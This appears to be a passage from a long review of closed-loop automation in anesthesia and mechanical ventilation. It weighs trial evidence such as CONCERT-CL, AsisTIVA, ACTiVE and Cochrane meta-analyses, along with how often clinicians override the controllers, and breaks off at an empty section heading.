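AMED argues that using automation to steady circulation should also make automatic anesthetic dosing more precise. The developers have combined the fluid and blood pressure programs and tested them at four hospitals, with data from 116 patients. As of June 2025, Nihon Kohden still had to bring the combined system up to current standards and apply for approval.

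### Does automation free the anesthesiologist's attention?

Automation reduces the number of manual dose changes. With CONCERT-CL, the controller adjusted propofol about 32 times an hour, and anesthesiologists adjusted remifentanil 2.6 times. In the comparison group, anesthesiologists made 6.8 propofol changes and 3.6 remifentanil changes an hour. They therefore made a manual change about every 23 minutes with automation, compared with about every six minutes without it. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in vascular and chest surgery in which automating both drugs reduced anesthesiologists' workload.

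Automation may help most when the anesthesiologist is busy with another task. In the phenylephrine trial, the manual group had eight episodes of low blood pressure lasting at least four readings in a row, and the automated group had none. The trial had only 20 patients and didn't measure attention, but an anesthesiologist who is putting in a breathing tube can easily leave low pressure untreated for a few minutes.

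It is less clear whether anesthesiologists use the freed time well. Japanese reviewers thought AsisTIVA could help with routine tasks but doubted it would shorten working hours, since an anesthesiologist still has to supervise it. They thought fewer manual steps could plausibly reduce mistakes, though the trial hadn't shown this. Staff can also still make mistakes when setting up the system. In that trial, they set up the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in reverse order for one patient, whom the investigators excluded from the main analysis.

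An anesthesiologist who only watches the controller may be less ready to take over than one who changes the dose every six minutes and so learns how the patient responds. If the signal fails during heavy bleeding, a supervising anesthesiologist has to work out the right dose in an emergency. Rare use would make this harder, and at 12 operations a month across a department, an individual might go weeks between cases. Xie and colleagues admitted anesthesiologists to their study only after a month of standard training and at least ten successful automated cases.

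The evidence for this worry is indirect. The rocuronium failures show that supervisors have to catch problems an alarm may miss, but not that automation makes supervisors slower to catch them. None of these trials compared how quickly anesthesiologists noticed a hidden fault with and without automation. A simulator study could safely make this comparison, for example by freezing the BIS reading or blocking a drug line halfway through a long, uneventful case.

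For now, the case for automation is strongest when each patient has one anesthesiologist, as in all of these trials. In Castañeda and colleagues' control-room arrangement, one anesthetist would cover several operations, so the attention freed by automation would go to other patients.

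## Does automated anesthesia work better than manual dosing, and how often do clinicians step in?

Automated anesthesia keeps BIS near its target for more of an operation than manual dosing does, and patients may wake up a minute or two sooner. Trials have not convincingly shown that patients recover better in ways they would notice. In the few trials that counted interventions, the share of patients for whom clinicians stepped in ranged from one in 60 to about half.

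### Time near the BIS target

Felippe and colleagues published the newest meta-analysis online in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in April 2026. It pools 17 trials with 1,898 patients to compare automated with manual dosing, according to *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026). The main measure was the share of time BIS stayed within 10 points of its target. Automation increased this by 17.6 percentage points, or about 21 minutes in a two-hour operation.

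According to Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, time with BIS below 40 was 17.2 points lower with automated dosing, while time above 60 didn't differ. Almost all of the gain therefore came from avoiding anesthesia that was deeper than intended. Clinicians tend to err on the deep side because they fear a patient will wake up during surgery.

The average gain over manual dosing has barely changed in nine years. In 2017, *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* pooled 15 anesthesia trials and put the gain between 11.7 and 23.1 points. Heterogeneity was above 75%, so most of the variation between the trials' results reflected real differences rather than chance.

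One such difference is how well the manual group did. In the CONCERT-CL trial, Liu and colleagues found that BIS was between 40 and 60 for an average of 84% of the time with automation and 80% without it. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) also report a median of 84% with automation, but only 56% with manual dosing. The automated groups did equally well, so the benefit of automation depended on how closely the anesthesiologists in the manual groups kept to the BIS range.

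Trials also use several error scores. If the target BIS is 50 and three readings are 45, 52 and 56, the errors are −10%, +4% and +12% of the target.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median performance error (bias) | Middle value of −10, 4 and 12 | 4% |
| Median absolute performance error | Middle value of 10, 4 and 12 | 10% |
| Wobble | Middle value of the distances from the bias: 14, 0 and 8 | 8% |
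| Global score | (10 + 8) ÷ share of time between 40 and 60, here 1 | 18 |

A lower median absolute error is better, but small differences mean little. *Closed-loop delivery systems versus manually controlled administration of total IV Anesthesia* (Cabrini and colleagues, 2017) found that automation reduced this error by 5.8 percentage points, or about 3 BIS points at a target of 50. Heterogeneity was 90%. In the CONCERT-CL trial, the reduction was 1.5 percentage points, or less than one BIS point.

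Preventing large errors seems more likely to matter. *A randomized controlled trial demonstrates that a novel closed-loop propofol system performs better* (Hemmerling, Charabati and colleagues, 2010) compared automated and manual dosing in 40 patients with a BIS target of 45. BIS was more than 30% off target (below about 31 or above about 59) 7% of the time with automated dosing and 19% of the time with manual dosing.

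### What a better BIS score can't show

The controller is designed to hold BIS at a target value, and performance in the trials is measured by how closely BIS stays at that target. An anesthesiologist has other goals too. An anesthesiologist dealing with sudden bleeding may reasonably leave a stable BIS of 37 alone for ten minutes, but those ten minutes count as poor control in the trial.

The score also depends on the monitor's accuracy. In the earlier example of interference, the patient's true BIS was 38 while the screen showed 50, so a trial would have recorded perfect control.

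Insulin trials are partly protected against this problem because HbA1c comes from a separate blood test, although time in range comes from the same sensor that guides the pump. Anesthesia trials have no routine equivalent to the HbA1c test.

The AsisTIVA trial used a broader measure with a similar weakness. Nagata and colleagues counted anesthesia as adequate only when sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation all met the trial's criteria. Anesthesia was adequate 87% of the time in the automatic group and 65% of the time in the manual group. Pain relief was adequate almost all the time in both groups, so the difference came from sedation and muscle relaxation.

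For muscle relaxation, the criterion was exactly one twitch on the monitor, which is what AsisTIVA aims for. The anesthesiologists in the manual group had the same instruction, but Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that many operations don't need such steady relaxation. A doctor who let it vary when the surgeon no longer needed it would have scored badly without harming the patient. (The trial officially tested only whether automation was no worse than manual control. Nagata and colleagues say they chose this modest goal partly to avoid making anesthesiologists anxious about their jobs.)

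Better BIS control would still be valuable if it reliably prevented harm, but whether it does is disputed even for manual dosing. Joosten and colleagues cite a review in which dosing guided by brain monitoring reduced cognitive problems three months after surgery, and a later trial that cast doubt on whether such monitoring prevents delirium (acute confusion).

Felippe and colleagues conclude that automation has a "superior safety profile in anesthetic depth control". Importantly, this conclusion applies only to depth control. Patients in the two groups needed similar amounts of propofol, and their use of drugs that raise blood pressure didn't differ.

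Medical Dialogues goes further and says automation didn't increase the risk of awareness during surgery. Its evidence, that time with BIS above 60 didn't increase, is indirect. If one patient in 1,000 became aware during surgery, all 17 trials together would contain only about two cases, too few to compare the groups.

### Waking up, blood pressure and side effects

Felippe and colleagues found that clinicians could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes earlier on average after automated anesthesia. Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann reviewed trials up to November 2022 in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration* and found that recovery after propofol was 1.3 minutes shorter with automated dosing. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for most outcomes. The CONCERT-CL and AsisTIVA trials found no significant difference in recovery times. Even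 if recovery is a minute or two faster, few patients would notice.

Heart rate and blood pressure are a somewhat better test, because most anesthetic controllers aren't designed to hold them at a target. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems* pooled 20 studies with 1,402 people. Mean blood pressure was under control 88.2% of the time with automation and 85.1% with manual dosing, a difference of about four minutes in a two-hour operation. Heart rate was under control 90.9% and 86.6% of the time, a difference of about five minutes. However, the studies measured these outcomes in very different ways, according to the review.

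In the AsisTIVA trial, 54 of 60 patients in the automatic group had at least one adverse event during surgery or in the next 48 hours, compared with all 60 in the manual group. None were severe. This count is a weak measure of safety because nearly every patient had an event of some kind.

### Memory and thinking after surgery

Older patients sometimes have trouble with memory or concentration after surgery, and some researchers suspect that overly deep anesthesia contributes. Joosten and colleagues tested whether automated anesthesia could help in 90 patients aged 60 and over at a Brussels hospital.

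The automated group had three separate controllers. One gave propofol and remifentanil according to BIS, changing only remifentanil when BIS was slightly off target and both drugs when it was far off. Another gave fluids according to measured blood flow. The third adjusted the ventilator to keep exhaled carbon dioxide between 32 and 38 mmHg. In the manual group, clinicians made all these decisions, also aiming for a BIS of 40 to 60.

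All three controllers did well on their own measures. Exhaled carbon dioxide, for example, was in range 80% of the time with automation and 48% without. The main outcome was the change in score on a 30-point test of memory, attention and language from before surgery to about a week after it. The median change was zero in the automated group and a loss of one point in the manual group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and a similar difference remained at three months.

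This result is fragile. When Joosten and colleagues adjusted scores after surgery for each patient's score before it, the difference shrank to 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6). At three months it was 1.1 points, just short of statistical significance. Both groups had a median score of 27 before surgery, one week after and three months after. The groups also showed no difference on more specific tests of memory and concentration or on questionnaires about recovery and quality of life.

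The groups also differed in ways other than automation. Three investigators who were experts in the controllers treated every patient in the automated group, while colleagues outside the study treated the manual group. The automated group had more detailed blood flow monitoring. Even if the benefit is real, it could come from any of the three controllers or from the experts.

Joosten and colleagues found that patients who spent more time with BIS below 40 tended to lose more points on the test. The correlation was only 0.22, so time below 40 accounted for about 5% of the variation in score changes. Patients who are more vulnerable to cognitive problems may also have a lower BIS at the same dose, in which case lighter anesthesia wouldn't necessarily protect them.

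A larger French trial tested the drug controller without the other two. In *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion*, Besch, Vettoretti and colleagues (2018) planned to enroll 204 patients, with two in the automated group for every one in the manual group. Mahr, Bouhake and colleagues (2021) reported the trial's results in *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion of Propofol*. Automation did not significantly reduce neurocognitive disorders after surgery.

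The simplest explanation for the different results is that the Brussels finding was due to chance or to the imbalance between the trial's groups. But the trials also automated different things. If the benefit in Brussels came from better ventilation or fluid management, a trial that automated only the anesthetic drugs would not show it.

The two trials also measured different things. Joosten and colleagues compared changes in a score, so a typical loss of one point could affect the result. The French researchers counted patients who declined unusually far on at least two tests, or on the average of all the tests, compared with people of a similar age who hadn't had surgery. Small losses in many patients could leave this count unchanged. The French researchers also tested patients within 72 hours of surgery, when lingering drugs and poor sleep may obscure the effect of anesthetic depth. Joosten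 and colleagues, in Brussels, first tested patients three to ten days after surgery.

The French trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. Besch and colleagues chose its size to detect a fall in the rate of cognitive problems from 26% to 10%. If automation had cut the rate only to 20%, a trial of 204 patients would have had about a one in six chance of finding a significant difference. The trial was part of a larger one, ELA, designed to test whether automated dosing reduces deaths within a year of surgery, which matters far more to patients than time in a BIS range.

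Joosten and colleagues also cite a trial in which patients given automated anesthesia did better on a short cognitive test 15 minutes after waking than patients dosed manually. Some patients in the manual group received anesthetic gas instead of propofol, so the drug as well as the controller could have affected the result.

### Automatic pain relief in burn surgery

In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) tested a controller that adjusted only remifentanil, while anesthesiologists adjusted propofol by hand in both groups. Among 52 adults having burn surgery in Lille, BIS was between 40 and 60 for a median of only 37% of the time with automation and 43% with standard practice. Because propofol was adjusted by hand, these numbers don't measure how well a BIS controller works, so they don't contradict the other trials.

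Manual dosing can be far off target. BIS was below 40 for more than half the time in both groups, although the anesthesiologists could see the monitor and were following written rules for adjusting propofol. Automating propofol might have helped these patients more than it helped those in the CONCERT-CL trial, where the manual group was already in range 80% of the time.

The Lille controller uses the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI), a number from 0 to 100 based on small variations in heart rate. A low value suggests the body is reacting to pain. The controller targets an average ANI between 50 and 75, and reduces or stops remifentanil if blood pressure or heart rate drops too far.

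Patients in the automatic group received 18% less remifentanil than those in the manual group, with similar pain scores and need for morphine after surgery. The manual group started remifentanil on a different schedule, which may explain some of the difference. Hureau and colleagues say the reduction may be too small to matter clinically. The controller was no better than the anesthesiologists at keeping ANI between 50 and 70, and both groups spent a median of 46% of the time in that range.

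Hureau and colleagues report that heart rate and blood pressure were too high or too low for a median of 4.2% of the operation with automation and 19.4% without it. But these medians include only patients who had at least one such episode, 12 in the automatic group and 8 in the manual group. With all patients included, both medians would be zero. Automation seems to have shortened the episodes, and the automatic group had somewhat fewer of them (21 against 27), though they affected more patients.

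### How often clinicians step in

Five of these trials describe how automatic control went during surgery in enough detail to compare.

| Trial | Automated patients | Interventions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joosten and colleagues | 45 | Overrode the upper limit on propofol in 9 patients and on remifentanil in 13 | To keep BIS between 40 and 60 |
| Hureau and colleagues | 26 | Interrupted automatic mode 13 times, in 9 patients | To give extra remifentanil when the patient reacted to surgery |
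| Nagata and colleagues | 60 | Discontinued 1 patient during surgery | Apparently, staff had set up two pumps in reverse order |
| Liu and colleagues | 90 | No count | None given |
| Schiavo and colleagues | 139 | No count | None given |

Two of the five trials, with 229 of the 360 patients who received automated anesthesia, include no count of manual interventions. Liu and colleagues don't report how often anesthesiologists gave drugs by hand or switched to manual infusion. Schiavo and colleagues write that ACTIVA carried out induction and maintenance automatically in all 139 patients. This suggests that clinicians never abandoned automatic control, but they could still have given extra doses by hand.

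The available counts aren't comparable, because Joosten and colleagues counted changes to a limit, while Hureau and colleagues counted interruptions of automatic mode. No patient in the Brussels trial had more than one override, which, taken literally, means clinicians intervened in 22 patients, or 49%. In Lille the figure was 35%. Nagata and colleagues had expected about 5% of patients, or three in 60, to switch to manual control, but report only the one discontinuation.

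Trials can also make automation look better by excluding patients when something goes wrong. Nagata and colleagues left the discontinued patient out of their main analysis, but even a score of zero for that patient would have lowered the automatic group's average only from 87% to 86%.

Liu and colleagues report excluding one patient from the automated group and three from the manual group because of a false BIS signal, a short operation or an operating error. They don't say which reason applied to which patient, so it's unclear whether the patient excluded from the automated group had a technical failure. Removing three of the 90 manual patients should also leave 87, but the analysis includes 86.

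Technical problems also affected *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, a small pilot study of sedation after surgery. The researchers excluded two of the 16 patients using one controller because of a data recording problem. That controller was active for an average of 93% of the session, which leaves about 24 minutes without automatic control in a session of average length. A second controller was active for 99%. Trials during surgery could easily report the percentage of time under automatic control too, as insulin studies do.

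### Machine failure or clinician distrust?

Clinicians may intervene because the controller has failed or because they don't trust a controller that is working well. If BIS rises to 62 and the anesthesiologist gives propofol by hand, this counts as an intervention whether the controller was too slow or was about to give the same dose.

In the Brussels trial, the designers capped the target concentrations at 3 µg/mL for propofol and 8 ng/mL for remifentanil. Clinicians overrode these caps when a patient needed more drug to stay in the BIS range. They agreed with the controller's goal but found its safety limits too strict, so the overrides probably weren't a sign of failure or distrust. The 84% of time in range therefore reflects both the controller's dosing and the clinicians' overrides.

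The interruptions in Lille look more like a limit of the design. When ANI drops sharply, the controller gives a small bolus, whose size depends on the current infusion rate. For a 70 kg patient receiving the trial's median dose of 0.125 µg/kg/min, the bolus adds

(2 × 0.125 + 0.0375) µg/kg/min × 70 kg × 1/6 min ≈ 3.4 µg

of remifentanil. In manual mode, the same software can deliver a bolus of 1 µg/kg, or 70 µg, about 20 times as much. The controller can repeat its small bolus, but only after a 30-second wait. A rise in blood pressure doesn't make it increase the dose unless ANI also falls. An anesthesiologist who sees a patient react strongly to the surgeon therefore has a good reason to step in, even if the software is working exactly as designed. Hureau and colleagues report no software malfunctions.

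The AsisTIVA discontinuation seems to have resulted from a human error in setting up the equipment. Running three drugs on one system may have made the error easier to make, but counting the case as a bad dosing decision or a doctor's loss of confidence would be misleading.

A low intervention rate may mean that the controller needed no help, or that the anesthesiologist didn't notice when it did. The trial's instructions can also affect the rate, because a researcher testing automatic control has a reason to leave it on. In Brussels, the clinicians supervising the controllers were investigators in the trial, and several of the investigators had financial ties to companies developing closed-loop systems. Ordinary anesthesiologists might override more often because they know the system less well, or less often because they don't recognize its mistakes.

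Recording the reason for each intervention would help. NICE, which issues health guidance in England, describes in its *Evidence review* an Australian study of a system that automatically controls anesthetic gas. Anesthetists could report why they had decided not to use the system, but the reports were voluntary, so they may have missed the busiest and most difficult cases.

A better record of each intervention would also include the dose the controller had planned for the next few minutes and a reason selected by the anesthesiologist, such as "bad signal", "patient moved" or "bleeding". The intervention was probably unnecessary if the planned dose was close to the one the anesthesiologist gave, and probably right if the controller was about to do nothing while the patient was moving.

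## How do automated ventilators share control, and do patients benefit?

INTELLiVENT-ASV is a ventilator mode that automatically adjusts a patient's breaths, oxygen and PEEP to meet targets and stay within limits that clinicians choose. In its largest trial, patients had no more days alive and off the ventilator than patients whose settings clinicians adjusted by hand. Earlier, smaller trials of automated ventilation had suggested that automation shortens time on the ventilator by about a quarter.

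The Swiss manufacturer Hamilton Medical says on its *INTELLiVENT®-ASV®* page that the mode turns clinicians "from a knob-turner into a supervisor". Clinicians who use it still have a lot to decide.

### From two sensors to four settings

To start, the clinician enters the patient's height and sex. The ventilator uses these to estimate a healthy body weight, because lung size depends on height and not on fat. The clinician then picks one of four conditions, each with its own default targets. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* (2026), a review of the mode's largest trial, lists the ones used there:

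| Condition | Carbon dioxide in exhaled air | Oxygen saturation | PEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lungs | 35 to 45 mmHg | 92% to 96% | Automatic, typically 5 cmH₂O |
| Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) | Not listed; breathing volume about 120% of normal | 88% to 94% | Automatic, typically 8 to 16 cmH₂O |
| Chronically high carbon dioxide | 45 to 55 mmHg | Not listed | Manual |
| Brain injury | About 35 mmHg | 95% to 99% | Manual |

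The clinician can change any of these targets at any time.

When a patient isn't breathing independently, the ventilator uses exhaled carbon dioxide to adjust how much air it moves per minute, increasing the amount if carbon dioxide rises above the target range. Once the patient starts to breathe, the ventilator aims for a target breathing rate instead (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013, *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*).

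The ventilator also has to divide that volume into breaths. Suppose it needs to deliver 7 liters a minute, and the first 150 mL of each breath only fills the airways, where no gas exchange takes place:

| Breaths a minute | Size of each breath | Air reaching the lungs' gas-exchange surface |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 350 mL | 20 × (350 − 150) = 4.0 liters |
| 14 | 500 mL | 14 × (500 − 150) = 4.9 liters |

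Small breaths waste air, but large ones take more pressure and can injure the lungs. *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements* describes two formulas for balancing the two. The Otis equation finds the combination of breath size and breathing rate that takes the least work, and the Mead equation helps keep the pressure of each breath low.

The ventilator adjusts the other two settings, oxygen concentration and PEEP, based on oxygen saturation, which a light sensor on the skin measures. When saturation falls below target, the ventilator raises them according to a standard table that pairs oxygen levels with PEEP levels. Clinicians limit the range of each setting. The protocol for a trial after heart surgery, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, limits PEEP to between 5 and 12 cmH₂O and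 oxygen to between 30% and 100%.

Clinicians need to check the carbon dioxide target because the level in exhaled air is only a proxy for the level in blood. In a patient with badly damaged lungs, exhaled carbon dioxide might be 40 mmHg while the level in arterial blood is 55. The controller makes no change, since 40 is within the normal range. A clinician who sees the blood test can lower the exhaled target to between 20 and 30, which should bring the blood level to between 35 and 45 if the gap stays at 15. In the study by Arnal and colleagues, staff made this kind of adjustment whenever the gap exceeded 5 mmHg in a patient who wasn't breathing independently.

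### Switching off one controller

The volume, PEEP and oxygen controllers can each run automatically or manually. In a patient with a brain injury, PEEP stays manual because pressure in the chest can slow blood draining from the head. The ventilator still adjusts the oxygen concentration and the volume of breathing. AsisTIVA's three anesthetic drugs can also be controlled automatically or manually, but not in every combination.

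Arnal and colleagues recorded how often staff needed to switch controllers off. They followed 100 patients at a French hospital for a total of 392 days on the ventilator. All three controllers were active for 95% of that time, and no patient had to change to another ventilator mode.

| Controller switched off | Patients | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and PEEP | 7 | Poor signal from the oxygen sensor |
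| PEEP only | 3 | Manual adjustment for lung mechanics (2), collapsed lung (1) |
| Volume | 2 | Large gap between exhaled and blood carbon dioxide, with severe acidosis |
| Oxygen only | 1 | Too much oxygen in the blood |

Five of the seven patients with a poor oxygen signal were in shock, which reduces blood flow to the skin. The sensor therefore tends to fail in some of the sickest patients, and staff have to take over oxygen and PEEP when mistakes are most dangerous. The study had no comparison group, and some of its authors worked for Hamilton Medical. Its results suggest that the mode runs well but provide little evidence about whether patients benefit.

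### Automated weaning

Weaning means reducing a ventilator's support until the patient can breathe without it. INTELLiVENT-ASV can do most of this automatically. Its Quick Wean function gradually lowers the target volume of breathing and allows exhaled carbon dioxide to run 5 mmHg higher, which encourages the patient to breathe. If breathing becomes too weak or oxygen falls, the ventilator restores the earlier level of support.

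The ventilator can also run a spontaneous breathing trial, a test of about 30 minutes on minimal support. If the patient fails, the test stops and support returns. Clinicians choose whether to use this function.

If the patient passes, the breathing tube stays in until a clinician removes it. *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022) lists the criteria for removal in the ACTiVE trial. Besides breathing well, the patient had to be awake and cooperative, cough adequately, and have a normal temperature and stable circulation. A ventilator can't check whether someone follows instructions or can clear their own throat, which is a good reason to leave this decision with a person.

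Waiting for clinicians to remove the tube also limits how much time automation can save. If a patient passes the breathing test at 3 a.m. but the tube stays in until the 9 a.m. round, the patient loses six hours that faster weaning could have saved.

### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the results of ACTiVE, which compared INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Within an hour of starting ventilation, doctors enrolled adults they expected to need it for at least 24 hours. Recruitment ran from October 2020 to June 2025, and the analysis covers 1,201 patients.

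In the conventional group, clinicians chose the settings under a strict protocol. They kept breaths small and pressures low, and checked three times a day whether the patient could start breathing with less help. Both groups had the same rules for sedation and for removing the tube.

| | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 602 | 599 |
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
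| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors only | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe lack of oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Ventilator-free days did not differ significantly between automated and conventional ventilation (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The median was slightly higher with automation, but the odds ratio takes in every patient rather than only the middle one, and a value below 1 seems to lean slightly toward conventional ventilation. That would fit the time survivors spent on the ventilator, which was an estimated 0.7 days longer with automation (interval 0 to 1.4 days).

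#### Patients excluded for lack of consent

The trial randomized 1,514 patients but excluded 313 (21%) from the analysis. Unconscious patients can't consent to join a trial, and waiting for a relative would have delayed treatment, so doctors enrolled patients first and asked for written consent within 72 hours. Without that consent, the researchers could not use the patient's data.

The losses were similar in the two groups, at 19.9% with automation and 21.4% without, which makes serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. A patient's early death or a family's distress could have prevented consent, and the reasons may have differed between the groups.

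#### Better ventilation, measured in few patients

ACTiVE also measured the quality of ventilation, using zones defined for measures such as breath size, pressure and oxygen. With automation, 26.9% of ventilation fell in the "critical" zone, compared with 45.0% without it. The odds of being in a better zone were 1.5 times as high with automation.

This comparison covers only 13% of the patients, about 156 people, because it required detailed data that many ventilators in the trial didn't supply. These patients may not represent the rest. The measure also favors the algorithm, since it is based on keeping numbers in ranges close to the algorithm's own targets. BIS scores have the same weakness in anesthesia trials, and so does the exhaled carbon dioxide result from the Brussels surgical trial.

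A smaller study found no such advantage for oxygen. In *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, Botta, van Meenen and colleagues (2024) gave 53 patients about three hours each of automated and conventional ventilation, in random order. An average of 45.9% of breaths were in the best oxygen zone with both. But most of these patients were stable, so the automation had little to correct.

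#### Fewer emergencies?

With automation, about 5 fewer patients in every 100 had a severe lack of oxygen, and severe buildup of carbon dioxide was also less common. About 6 fewer in every 100 received rescue treatments, mainly prone positioning, in which staff turn the patient face down to improve oxygen levels.

None of these differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual 5% level, 20 independent tests with no real effects have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

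The safety results could still be real. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* (Goossen, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) covers 51 randomized trials of automated ventilation, and two of its INTELLiVENT-ASV trials also found fewer episodes of low oxygen. But staff in ACTiVE knew which mode each patient was on, which may have affected their decisions about prone positioning. The lower number of emergencies also didn't reduce deaths.

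### How often do clinicians change the targets?

Patients in ACTiVE's automated group spent a median of 96% of their ventilator hours in the assigned mode, compared with 100% in the conventional group. Clinicians therefore rarely switched patients off INTELLiVENT-ASV, but these figures don't measure how often they overrode it.

Adherence counts the time a patient spends in the assigned mode, even when clinicians override part of the automation. If a nurse thinks the ventilator is giving too much oxygen and lowers the saturation target from 92–96% to 88–92%, adherence stays at 100%. The same is true if a doctor caps PEEP or switches its controller to manual. About a quarter of ACTiVE's patients were ventilated for neurological problems and another quarter for cardiac arrest, which often injures the brain. If clinicians chose the brain injury setting for these patients, up to half the group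 may have had manual PEEP during hours counted as automated. Insulin pump statistics have a similar problem when they count an Omnipod 5 in its Limited state as automated.

Arnal and colleagues required staff to review the targets at least twice a day, which comes to nearly 800 reviews over 392 days. They don't report how many of these reviews led to a change in the targets, and none of the other studies here counts such changes.

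Researchers have more often counted manual changes to the ventilator's settings, which clearly fall with automation. Goossen and colleagues list four trials in which staff made fewer of these changes with INTELLiVENT-ASV than with conventional ventilation.

Fewer adjustments don't necessarily mean less work. In the three-hour comparison, Botta and colleagues also counted alarms related to oxygen:

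| Average per patient, in about three hours | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Manual changes to oxygen or PEEP | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Oxygen-related alarms | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Total duration of alarms | 6.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

Automation added about seven alarms for each manual change it saved. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, because everyone involved had used the mode extensively. Botta and colleagues suggest that some of the alarms exist only in automated mode, such as a warning that the oxygen controller has switched itself off. Those alarms are useful because staff need to know when control has returned to them. But someone has to respond to them, and frequent alarms can disturb patients' sleep.

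Goossen and colleagues conclude that no trial has measured workload in enough detail. They suggest scoring all of a nurse's activities, including those unrelated to the ventilator. This would show whether automation frees time for other care or replaces turning knobs with checking alarms.

### Why did earlier trials find a benefit?

The case for automation was much stronger before ACTiVE. In a Cochrane review, *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025) pooled 51 trials with 3,929 participants and found that automation shortened ventilation by 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%). They analyzed the logarithm of ventilation time because a few patients stay on ventilators for a very long time and would distort an ordinary average. The pooled difference was −0.28 on the log scale, and e^−0.28 is 0.76, so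 100 hours of ventilation would become 76.

Cochrane's *Can automated systems reduce the time people spend on breathing machines* estimates that automated systems shorten adults' time on a ventilator by about 1.7 days. Patients on these systems also needed fewer tracheostomies (breathing holes in the neck) and were less likely to need the breathing tube put back in. Mortality did not clearly differ.

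ACTiVE might have missed a benefit of that size in its main outcome, because its researchers planned for a difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days. Survivors in the conventional group spent 2.6 days on the ventilator, so a 24% cut would save them about 0.6 days. Only the 63% of patients who survived could gain from this, so the average gain across all patients would be 0.4 ventilator-free days. Even a saving of 1.7 days per survivor would raise the average by only 1.1 days.

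However, low statistical power can't fully explain the conflict. When ACTiVE directly compared survivors' time on the ventilator, the interval ran from no difference to 1.4 days longer with automation, so a saving of 0.6 days lies well outside it.

#### Different systems

The Cochrane review covers eleven systems, ten of them commercial, that work in different ways. An earlier version, *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2015), found that SmartCare, a German system, shortened weaning by 28%. For ASV, the simpler mode from which Hamilton developed INTELLiVENT-ASV, the reduction was 3%, with an interval from 10% shorter to 5% longer.

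Eight of the trials that Goossen and colleagues reviewed tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, and their summary shows no improvement in patient outcomes in any of them.

But the evidence on ASV has changed since 2015. In the same summary, at least eight of 14 ASV trials that reported patient outcomes found an improvement. It would be odd if ASV helped patients and a mode that adds automatic oxygen and PEEP did not. The difference in results may be due more to the patients than to the software, because many of the ASV trials enrolled people recovering from surgery or with chronic lung disease.

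#### Smaller trials

The 51 trials in the Cochrane analysis averaged 77 participants. Small trials with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished, which can make a treatment look better than it is. According to NEJM Clinician, most of the earlier studies were small or took place in units with variable practices.

Of the trials in Goossen and colleagues' summary that reported patient outcomes, 16 of the 28 with fewer than 100 patients found an improvement, compared with one of the five with more than 200. According to the text, a second large trial also shortened ventilation. The comparison is rough, but if automation worked equally well everywhere, the large trials should have detected the benefit more often than the small ones.

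Another large trial has since had a similar result with a different system. *Proportional-Assist Ventilation for Minimizing the Duration of Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) reports PROMIZING, a trial of PAV+, a mode that gives more help when the patient makes more effort. According to Sant Pau, a Barcelona hospital that took part, the trial randomized 573 patients at 23 hospitals. The time patients took to get off the ventilator did not differ significantly between PAV+ and ordinary pressure support.

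All of PROMIZING's patients had already failed a breathing test, so they had more to gain from better weaning than the patients in ACTiVE. Many ACTiVE patients were unconscious after a cardiac arrest or brain injury and had to wake up before anyone could remove the tube. Better ventilator settings can't wake them sooner. PROMIZING still found no clear benefit for its patients.

#### A strict protocol in the control group

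Automation can shorten ventilation by detecting that a patient is ready to come off the ventilator when nobody has checked. In ACTiVE, clinicians checked patients in the conventional group three times a day, so automation had fewer chances to detect readiness that clinicians would have missed.

It is less clear whether this accounts for the earlier results. In their main analysis in 2015, Rose and colleagues found no difference between trials that compared automation with a weaning protocol and those that compared it with usual care. When they analyzed hours instead of their logarithms, automation saved 30 hours compared with usual care (interval 0.35 to 61 hours) and had no clear effect compared with a protocol. However, only five of the 21 trials used usual care, and a few patients with very long stays can dominate an analysis in ordinary hours.

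Trial size looks like the best-supported explanation, because large trials of two systems found no benefit. ACTiVE's strict protocol probably also contributed to its null result. If so, automation may still shorten ventilation in hospitals that check patients less often, which would matter to hospitals short of staff.

### Units with few specialists

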